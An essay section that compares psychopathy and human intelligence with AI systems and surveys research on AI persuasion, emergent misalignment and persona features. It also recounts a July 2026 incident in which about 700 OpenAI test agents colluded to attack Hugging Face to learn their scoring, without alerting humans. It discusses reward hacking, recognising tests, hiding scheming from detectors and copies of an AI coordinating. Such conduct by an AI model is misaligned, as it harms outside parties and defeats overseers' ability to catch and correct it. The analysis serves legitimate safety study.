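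Cleverer offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, asked 465 people with very high IQs and 756 controls about eight acts, most of them violent crimes. The high-IQ group admitted to more of them and reported more arrests, but fewer convictions. This is a reason to be careful with court records, but it doesn't show that very clever people are more violent than average, because only the high-IQ group included prisoners. The controls were also fairly bright, with an average IQ of 115.4 (Oleson, 2016, *Criminal Genius*), so few of them were of below-average intelligence.

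Even if court records were perfect, a lower crime rate could reflect better judgement rather than greater concern for others, because violent crime is often a bad plan. One man in Hare's book turned to violent robbery because he had left his wallet at home. A cleverer man with no more sympathy would probably have gone back for it. Criminal records also leave out harm that the state permits or orders, such as the harm Best and Ohlendorf did as respectable officials in 1942.

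### Why cleverer groups cooperate

Laboratory games make it easier to separate foresight from moral concern. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play. In the main sessions, higher and lower scorers played in separate groups, though hardly any of them guessed why they were in theirs. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

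The central game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 12 and the defector 50. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise each player got a new partner.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher scorers cooperated in 80 to 90 per cent of choices and the lower scorers in about 40 per cent. The lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 units immediately but put the rest of the partnership at risk.

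Several other results suggest that foresight explains most of the difference:

- When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Defecting against a cooperator still gained 2 units and cost the other player 36, so concern for the other player should have mattered as much as before.
- In two other games, where breaking a successful arrangement brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well.
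- Asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose that each player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until someone defects, then never again. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, games last four rounds on average, and a selfish player earns more by cooperating if more than about 16 per cent of partners are cooperators. With a 50 per cent chance, that threshold rises to about 38 per cent. A player who cared only about his own earnings would therefore have good reason to cooperate in the long games and be more wary in the short ones.

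Some evidence points the other way. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues in which people played a trust game only once. The more intelligent players handed over more money when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave back more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. No later round could reward them for this, so self-interested foresight doesn't explain it. A sense of fairness might explain it, or a habit learned in situations where people do meet again.

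Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less when they knew one another's intelligence, because the brighter ones had less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In a game where the players had to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the brighter ones tried to force the outcome they liked best. They gave way when the stakes were more unequal, which looks more like calculation than goodwill.

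Foresight prevents a lot of harm, but it mainly protects people who can retaliate later. A swindler who plans to disappear has no selfish reason to be fair to the pensioner he is robbing, and the Jews whom Eichmann deported could not punish him later.

### Would a cleverer mind discover what is right?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some of them argue against the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a capable enough mind would discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and that a rational mind that discovered them would act on them. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) traces the idea that moral knowledge leads to moral action back at least to Socrates, who thought that nobody does wrong knowingly.

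Realists sometimes illustrate the argument with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows that pain feels just as bad on Tuesdays as on other days. Most people think his attitude is irrational, and realists infer that a mind that became rational enough would give it up. They think such a mind would also give up indifference to other people's pain.

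But Parfit's man hasn't overlooked any ordinary fact, and he can plan his week well. He would not discover a mistake by getting better at predicting and planning. If we define intelligence to include having reasonable aims, then intelligent minds will have them by definition, but we learn nothing from this about which aims strategic skill leads to.

A common objection to the realists is that psychopaths know what is right and don't care. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, describes them as capable of basic means-end reasoning but profoundly impaired in moral reasoning, and says that they typically score at or above average on intelligence tests. The meta-analyses described earlier found scores slightly below average. Realists have two further replies:

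- Psychopaths may not be rational enough to count. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired.
- They may know what other people call wrong without believing it themselves, which the forced-choice test couldn't rule out.

Both replies are reasonable, so psychopaths don't refute moral realism or the realists' argument against orthogonality. A better counterexample would be someone who reasons well, sincerely judges that his conduct is wrong, and has no motivation to stop. Ideologues instead cast doubt on the claim that thinking leads to moral truth, because people who reason carefully from a false starting point often end up with a more elaborate version of it.

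Realists can still say that all these people were far less intelligent than the minds their claim is about. Human cases can't answer that objection. Only about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher. IQ ranks people against one another, and on the usual bell curve a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, many times the number of people alive. A trend in Swedish conscripts therefore can't show whether morality would keep improving with intelligence far beyond the human range.

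### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people seem to assume that intelligence and morality rise together. Myers and Everett tested for this assumption in nine studies of British adults. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the samples they list add up to 3,913. Participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. In some studies, they learned only that Tom or OmegaAI had very high or very low intelligence. In others, a breakthrough suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent.

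Participants generally expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. This could mean only that they expected it to understand moral rules better. The later studies therefore separated moral competence, such as knowing the rules and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. These studies also defined intelligence for participants as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

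In one of these studies, the breakthrough raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, with little difference between Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. So people expected an agent that became better at reaching its goals to care more about others too, and expected this more of the machine than of the man. When participants in a further study were asked directly how much each would change, the difference between man and machine disappeared.

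For Tom, the expectation has some support, since cleverer people commit fewer crimes and cooperate more in long games. It is harder to defend for a machine, which may not share human motives. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people who attribute the good behaviour to intelligence may see less need for that training.

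However, higher intelligence made OmegaAI seem more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in others, and made no difference in the rest. In the study that asked directly about change, participants expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, which is sensible to expect of anyone who gains a great deal of power.

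## Where does the comparison with AI systems break down?

Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a cleverer machine to care more about people. Headline writers often assume the opposite, as in the 2020 headline "All AIs are psychopaths". Nerantzi, who borrowed that headline for her title, makes the best case for taking the comparison seriously.

### What a psychopath and an AI agent share

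Nerantzi compares psychopaths with the AI agents described in textbooks, which are programs that are given a goal and choose whichever action they expect to achieve it best. The psychopaths she has in mind are the controlled, subclinical type, who are cold and manipulative but not reckless. She argues that both are good at finding means to their ends and lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. Both can also fake the emotions they lack. For example, a customer-service chatbot can tell from someone's words that he is angry and answer soothingly, though it has never been angry.

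Psychopaths and AI agents lack these emotions for different reasons. A psychopath has feelings and could in principle feel guilt, but something has gone wrong. An AI agent feels no guilt because, as far as anyone can tell, it feels nothing. Nerantzi mentions a 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues that linked callousness to a higher tolerance for pain, which would make the two causes slightly more alike, although people with a high tolerance for pain still know what it feels like.

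Nerantzi herself says the comparison isn't literal. There isn't enough evidence that any AI is conscious or able to feel pleasure and pain. AI agents are also autonomous only in a limited sense, because they select actions but can't choose or reassess their goals. If that is right, they are incapable of moral reflection, whereas nobody has shown that psychopaths are incapable of it.

The psychopaths and machines she compares match partly because she left out impulsive psychopaths and picked machines designed to maximise something. It is uncertain how many people fit her description, since even the most psychopathic managers in Babiak's study had some impulsive or antisocial traits. She also describes both psychopaths and machines as calculating their own interest, which is doubtful for the machines. When an AI agent manipulates a market, which is one of her examples, the money goes to its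 owner, so in this respect the agent is more like an official who never questions his orders than a psychopath who gets to spend what he makes.

These weaknesses barely affect Nerantzi's own argument, which is about whether the law is consistent. Most scholars who have written on the subject think an AI agent can't be criminally responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. If that is a good reason, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths, whom courts now hold responsible. If it isn't, the lack of moral emotions can't by itself excuse a machine, though other differences might.

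People who worry about AI safety want to use the comparison for the harder task of predicting how a machine will behave, which depends on how the machine finds its actions.

### Search or imitation?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post from February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the most powerful AI will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. By a ruthless sociopath he means an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument is about algorithms, and doesn't rely on research into human psychopaths:

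1. Some future AI will be able to run companies for years or invent new fields of science. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it has learned to predict what a skilled person would do, and does that.
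3. Search makes an AI ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever works.
4. Imitation doesn't, because the people whom the AI imitates mostly aren't ruthless.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence requires search.

The claim about search is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Suppose programmers want an honest system and take away 10 points whenever they catch it lying. If each lie gains the system 1 point and they catch 5 per cent of lies, each lie still earns it 0.5 points on average. Honesty scores better only if they catch more than 10 per cent. The programmers meant to teach the system that lying is bad, but they taught it, in Byrnes's words, that "it's bad to get caught lying". Similarly, a system that searches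 for ways to make someone happy may find that drugging the person works best.

Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems in the 2010s know this from experience. He also cites a 2020 post by the AI company DeepMind on "specification gaming", in which systems meet the literal objective in ways their designers did not intend.

Byrnes considers today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly imitative. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, and he thinks this pretraining stage gives them almost all their abilities. Companies then train them further, partly with reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that the reinforcement learning part of training keeps growing. Byrnes defends his view in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, partly on the grounds that a model learns something from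 every word it imitates but needs vastly more text to learn anything new through reinforcement learning. In the later *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he still leaves language models out of the dangerous class, but adds "At least, not primarily".

When asked what would count against his view, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a system with only reinforcement learning and no pretraining, and it wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved well after its written reasoning stopped resembling any human language.

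Cohen and Hutter also argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced AI systems trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction.

The claim that superintelligence requires search is harder to assess. Byrnes argues that people had the same brains in 30,000 BC as today, and invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would achieve anything similar. He expects language models to stay imitators and some other kind of AI to overtake them. The alternative he sees is that someone rebuilds them around search, and he thinks the result is ruthless in both cases. But nobody can run the box experiment, and claims about the limits of imitation are forecasts.

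### Could human motives survive the training?

A system can learn by both imitation and reinforcement. Victor Levoso, commenting on the post, suggested on the optimists' behalf that such a system might pursue goals effectively but have human-like goals, because it started out by imitating people. He himself thinks developers would probably make it ruthless by accident. Another commenter thought that training a model to have a good character, and repeating this training as it learns, would more likely than not be enough.

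Byrnes replied that inventing whole new fields requires a system to keep changing itself permanently as it learns. It needs some way to decide which new ideas are worth keeping, or mistakes will pile up. He thinks this amounts to an objective, and that the more the system learns from it, the less remains of the motives it picked up from human writing.

To take an invented example, if each round of learning removed 1 per cent of the remaining human motives, 37 per cent would be left after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. But if developers also used each round to restore 3 per cent of whatever was missing, the level would settle at 75 per cent. So Byrnes needs to show both that new learning erodes the old motives and that character training stops working on a system that has moved far from human writing. The second commenter also suggested that new experience can strengthen values,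 since people interpret events through the values they already have.

People are an obvious counterexample to the idea that search leads to ruthlessness, because they plan and learn from rewards, and most of them care about others. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this care to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists, but nobody has found it, and he allows that it might work only in something that grows up in a human body and community, at human speed.

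One more hopeful commenter argued that evolution favoured people who seemed to be good allies, which produced people who mostly are, and that developers could select AI systems in the same way. Byrnes answered that programmers normally write the reward themselves and don't leave it to selection. That fairly describes current practice, but developers could change it.

Byrnes makes a good case that a powerful search for a crudely specified reward is dangerous. His conclusion that every route to superintelligence leads to ruthlessness is much less secure, because it assumes that imitation alone will stop short of superintelligence and that every mixture of imitation and reward search will fail.

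### Drives and upbringing

Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithms, the word "sociopath" brings to mind a human being, and human psychopaths differ from machines in ways that have little to do with callousness.

Psychopaths have the same evolved drives for money, sex and status as everyone else, and a callous man who wanted none of these would have much less reason to hurt anyone. An AI system has no such appetites of its own, which makes its case less worrying. Eichmann resented his stalled career, for example, and a program that schedules trains would have no such motive. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that imitates people may also imitate their ambition. Bostrom also argued, in the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to gather resources and keep themselves running, because both help with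 almost any goal.

A language model has no childhood, so it can't learn from other children's crying the way Blair thinks most people do. But it reads more moral argument than any person could. This gives it moral knowledge, which psychopaths mostly have too. Whether it also gives the model anything like moral motivation is disputed.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says he thinks people, arguably apart from some sociopaths, have a built-in reward for other people's approval, which he calls Approval Reward. He thinks language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they imitate people who do. Optimists take this as a reason for hope, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more capable. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is similarly pessimistic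 about character training. It accepts that developers can fairly easily steer a model towards a helpful and harmless character learned from human writing, but considers this a risky plan for superintelligence.

This difference makes the AI case less worrying in familiar situations, where human writing contains plenty of decent examples to follow, but more worrying in situations that no human writer has faced. Human writing also contains bad examples, such as Himmler's speech at Posen, along with what people have written to condemn them.

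### Patience, copies and helpers

Many psychopaths defeat themselves, as Abbott did within weeks of his parole. The AI case is more worrying because an AI system needn't share their boredom, temper or taste for quick rewards, so it could carry out a harmful plan that a psychopath would have abandoned or revealed. Imprisoned psychopaths, the ones researchers know best, are therefore a poor guide to what a callous AI system could achieve. Byrnes thinks people in general are too weak at long-term planning to be very effective at ruthlessness, and he doesn't expect superintelligence to have that limitation.

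A psychopath also has only one body and one lifetime. Byrnes argues that anyone who could build one AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them, which would think faster than people and share whatever they learned. This is more worrying still, partly because callousness might not be confined to a minority. If 1.2 per cent of adults are psychopaths, a random staff of 1,000 would include about 12, and the other 988 might notice and object. A thousand copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so if one is callous, the rest probably are too.

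Copies of a callous AI could cooperate easily if they all wanted the same thing to happen in the world, but they would be rivals if each cared only about what happened to itself. Byrnes has no firm opinion on which is more likely, and one commenter thought shared goals were a big assumption.

Byrnes also uses Stalin as an example of how much power a single human-level mind can gain. But Stalin needed officials, policemen and clerks to carry out his orders, just as Eichmann needed railwaymen. Any of them could in principle refuse, so a ruthless leader has to keep persuading or frightening them. An AI system that could staff an operation with copies of itself wouldn't have to do this, which makes it more worrying than a human leader.

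For now, AI systems rely on people to supply their electricity and repair their computers. Those people could refuse, which is some protection, but the Holocaust is a reason not to count on it too heavily. Few of the policemen at Józefów accepted their commander's offer to excuse them from the shooting, and someone who repairs computers for an AI system may not even know what it is doing.

### Punishment and inspection

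Fear of prison or disgrace restrains many people who don't have much of a conscience. Nerantzi asks what punishment could mean to an agent that can't suffer, and suggests studying economic motives for avoiding it. A fine or a shutdown can still deter such an agent if it would interfere with the agent's goal. A machine that calculates consistently might respond to penalties more reliably than a psychopath, since men with high Factor 1 scores react only weakly to threats. But it would respond only when somebody was likely to catch it, as in the example of the honest system, whereas a person may feel ashamed even when nobody can find out.

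Reputation works partly because deception is hard to keep up. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could, he would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading one another. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories apart is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He thinks lying wears people out emotionally, not mentally, in which case it would not strain an AI system without emotions. On balance, the lack of shame and the ease of lying make the AI case more worrying, at least where nobody is watching.

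To separate concern for others from fear of consequences, Byrnes imagines Alice, a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter. Alice could comfort, ignore or torture her daughter, and nobody would ever know. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 per cent of people in Alice's place would comfort the daughter. His opponent agrees that parents care about their children, but says that many people choose not to look after their dying parents. Both were guessing about people, but developers don't have to rely on guesses about an AI system.

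Developers can record everything an AI system does, examine its internal workings, put it through the same situation thousands of times, restore an earlier version and train it again. No prison psychologist can do any of this with a psychopath. This is the most reassuring difference. If a system misbehaves in one in 1,000 situations of a given kind, developers who run 3,000 independent trials have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

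The calculation fails if the system can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Byrnes expects a superintelligent system to do this easily, and he isn't much more hopeful about reading its thoughts. Developers might face, for example, a model of the world with ten million unlabelled concepts and a billion links between them, which the system consults and edits several times a second. He thinks that even if developers could detect scheming, repeating the training would produce another schemer. Using the detector in training would teach the system to hide its thoughts.

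That is a serious objection to relying on a detector alone. But developers who caught a system scheming could change the reward or the data, train again and check the result, whereas nobody can raise a human psychopath a second time. The developers could also decide not to use the system.

The same control is dangerous if the owner has bad aims. Another commenter asked whom a controllable superintelligence would serve, and didn't trust company heads, governments or voters with it. Like the car seller at the dealership, an AI system that accepts any goal its owner sets is only as safe as its owner.

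### What human cases can prove about a machine

A single human case, such as Ohlendorf's, is enough to refute the claim that skill at reaching goals always brings concern for others, so nobody can assume that an AI system will be kind just because it is capable.

Proving that something exists in one kind of mind doesn't show how likely it is in another. In Byrnes's post, an imaginary optimist points out that almost none of the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are ruthless, and sees no reason to expect superintelligence to be different. Byrnes answers that AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do. He says that expecting them to be alike because they are all AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

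His answer applies equally to a pessimist who argues from psychopaths. Every psychopath researchers have studied had human genes and a human childhood, and the estimate of 1.2 per cent reflects both. The chance that a company's next model will be callous depends instead on how the company trains it.

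## Do present AI systems combine skill with shallow moral reflection?

Current AI models offer some evidence about what future ones will be like. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well current models persuade people and how they answer moral questions, and have deliberately made some callous. An incident in July 2026 also gave outsiders an unusually detailed record of what AI agents do when given an impossible task.

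### Out-arguing champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner, either an AI system or a person, tried to persuade the participant. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. A later experiment repeated this with professional canvassers.

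| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI systems' lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which wasn't statistically significant.

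The AI systems' lead came from writing more text, faster. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a partner had lied correlated at only .05 with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

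Champion-level persuasion at human speed is impressive, but nothing here suggests special insight into people. Success also didn't depend on honesty, so a system that ignored whether its claims were true would have been at no disadvantage.

In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p. A new donation decision some months later showed no effect of either conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the attitude experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

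Persuasion is only one part of strategic intelligence. The researchers chose the goal and told the AI systems to rely on information, so the experiments don't test whether a system can form its own plan or follow it for months.

### Right answers and right reasons

A model that can argue for anything can also argue well about ethics. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

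The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, gives an example in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether it is Monday or Tuesday. To test competence, researchers would vary both kinds of detail and check that a model's answer changes with the party but not with the weekday. They would also need new questions, since models' training data includes the standard ones and what experts wrote about them. Otherwise, a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

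Some results suggest that this is a real problem. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied how models and people respond to moral dilemmas. Rewording a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's advice, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. For instance, a model that tends to answer "no" would advise against reporting a friend's fraud if asked whether to report it, and against keeping quiet if asked whether to keep quiet. The wording influenced people too, but much less. On questions about cooperation and sacrifice, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, which the researchers think may come from training models to be helpful and harmless.

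Researchers disagree about whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models did better than lay people on standard moral stories, but that several did worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that irrelevant details changed how many moral considerations eight models listed, but had little effect on what those considerations were. This result concerns only identifying considerations, and a model could list every one correctly and still give advice that depends on how someone phrased the question.

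Present models have a lot of moral knowledge, but they apply it less consistently than people do. Even a model that applied it consistently could lack moral motivation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models don't have it.

Moral reflection is even harder to test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes an approach that comes close, in which Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) assess whether the justification for a policy survives critical scrutiny. To show reflection, a system would also have to change what it does when a justification fails.

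### Asked to play a villain

Several researchers have prompted models to act as people with the dark traits. In a 2026 study in Ethics & Behavior, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes the results; its author helped create one of the study's questionnaires, which measures kindly traits such as faith in humanity. Both the people and the models answered dilemmas designed for the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to moral norms separately from sensitivity to consequences.

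Among the people, those with darker traits were less sensitive to norms, much as Luke and colleagues had found. The language models' answers went in the same direction when the prompt described a dark character, but too far. Their sensitivity to norms fell almost to zero, which no group of people comes near. They also played Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists in practically the same way, although the researchers had explained the differences. (Since the CNI model's estimates can't go below zero, it can't tell a character who ignores norms from one who enjoys breaking them.)

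Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) got broadly similar results in *When AI “possesses” personality*, which used 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0. Assigning the models a good or evil personality changed their moral judgements, and the good traits, especially conscientiousness and integrity, mattered more than the evil ones.

These models were playing a role as instructed, which doesn't make them schemers any more than playing Iago well makes an actor one. *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model* (Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck, 2026) likewise treats dark-trait scores in models as context-dependent patterns of response rather than stable traits. The studies show what models have learned about villains, which is mostly the stereotype.

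### A narrow lesson with wide effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which were answers containing computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the model then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, although the researchers had not asked it to. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it affected about 20 per cent of answers from GPT-4o and about 50 per cent from the newer GPT-4.1.

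Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model probably learned from what such an answer implies about whoever gives it, since a teacher who shows a class a security flaw is helping, unlike a programmer who slips one into a customer's software.

Researchers can make a model callous and then test which of its abilities survived, which no ethics committee would let a psychologist do to people. Emergent misalignment is therefore the closest thing yet to an experiment that shifts values while leaving skill alone. But the claim that skill is unaffected needs evidence too. In a later experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the misaligned versions gave coherent answers more than 99 per cent of the time. That rules out a general breakdown, but not a decline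 in planning or reasoning, because a model could write clear sentences and still have become worse at both.

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is at most weak evidence that more capable models pick up bad aims more easily, because it comes from only two models, and they differ in more than ability.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation in the models' features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear when a model handles a certain kind of content. Researchers can artificially strengthen or weaken a feature, which they call steering. The 2025 version of the paper describes the feature that was most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the training text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this feature most strongly, so the researchers named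 it the "toxic persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Steering a single feature could cause a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

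A villainous persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the harmful training also weakened other features, and that strengthening some of these again could restore good behaviour. For many of these features, weakening them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. According to *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting*, the training might make the model behave worse in every role it plays, or it might make the model play a bad person in more situations.

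Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning mirrors human antisocial behaviour. The resemblance may arise simply because models learn about villains from human stories. A model would then resemble our idea of a villain whether or not anything inside it works as it does in a callous person.

Reducing the effect is also easier than confirming that it has gone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial data. The training raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the model towards honesty raised that score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, well above its level before the training, but more than 20 per cent of its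 answers were still misaligned.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a more worrying result by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried several remedies, including further training on harmless examples. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the material that had corrupted them. A developer who ran only the general tests would think the problem was solved.

All these experiments changed the aims a model expresses, but none measured whether the model examines its aims, before or after training. They are therefore better evidence that a skilled model can lack good values than that it can lack moral reflection.

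### Seven hundred agents

How AI systems answer questions may differ from how they act. The best evidence about their conduct comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit specified software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

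METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an oversight. They still sought a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Getting information about the scoring was a motive for 97 of them and the main motive for about 60. METR reports no category for a wish to harm Hugging Face.

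The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. One used stolen access but did not interfere with Hugging Face's running machines, because it saw serious ethical risks. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

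METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it. Some dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

By contrast, the agents paid a good deal of attention to one another's interests. Many shared discoveries that were useless for their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. One thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself.

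The counts are rough because METR relied heavily on AI systems that it says are often unreliable, and it didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. Some of its checks on whether agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 records. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what produces its actions.

### Callous, or absorbed in the task?

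Researchers usually describe psychopaths as knowing moral rules but being unmoved by them. An agent that asks whether an attack is ethical and then carries on resembles that description. The exceptions don't refute the comparison, since few psychopaths break every rule they know. But unlike psychopaths, who exploit the people around them, these agents gave up their own chances in order to help fellow agents. If they lacked concern for anyone, it was only for outsiders, which is closer to the group loyalty of some ideologues than to psychopathy.

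One of the investigators discussed the case in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation: the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can all help. On this reading, the agents needn't be generally indifferent to people. Training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, so they kept looking for another way when an honest attempt couldn't succeed. This explanation fits their interest in the scoring and the fact that the search for ways to cheat usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible.

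Narrow pursuit of a task doesn't explain the sacrifices, at least if each agent was pursuing its own task. Perhaps the agents came to treat passing the test as a shared goal, or imitated the teamwork in human writing. Even so, narrow pursuit of a task explains more of the record than psychopathy does, though it isn't much more reassuring for the company under attack. An agent that decides reporting a break-in isn't its job behaves like an official who leaves such questions to somebody else.

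The two readings predict different behaviour in other situations. If the agents are indifferent to outsiders, they should also harm outsiders for small conveniences when an honest solution is available. If they were absorbed in an impossible task, most of the misconduct should disappear once the task can be done, or once an agent can report without penalty that it can't be done. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would behave worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. OpenAI could run the comparison with the same models if it still has them and isolates them better than before.
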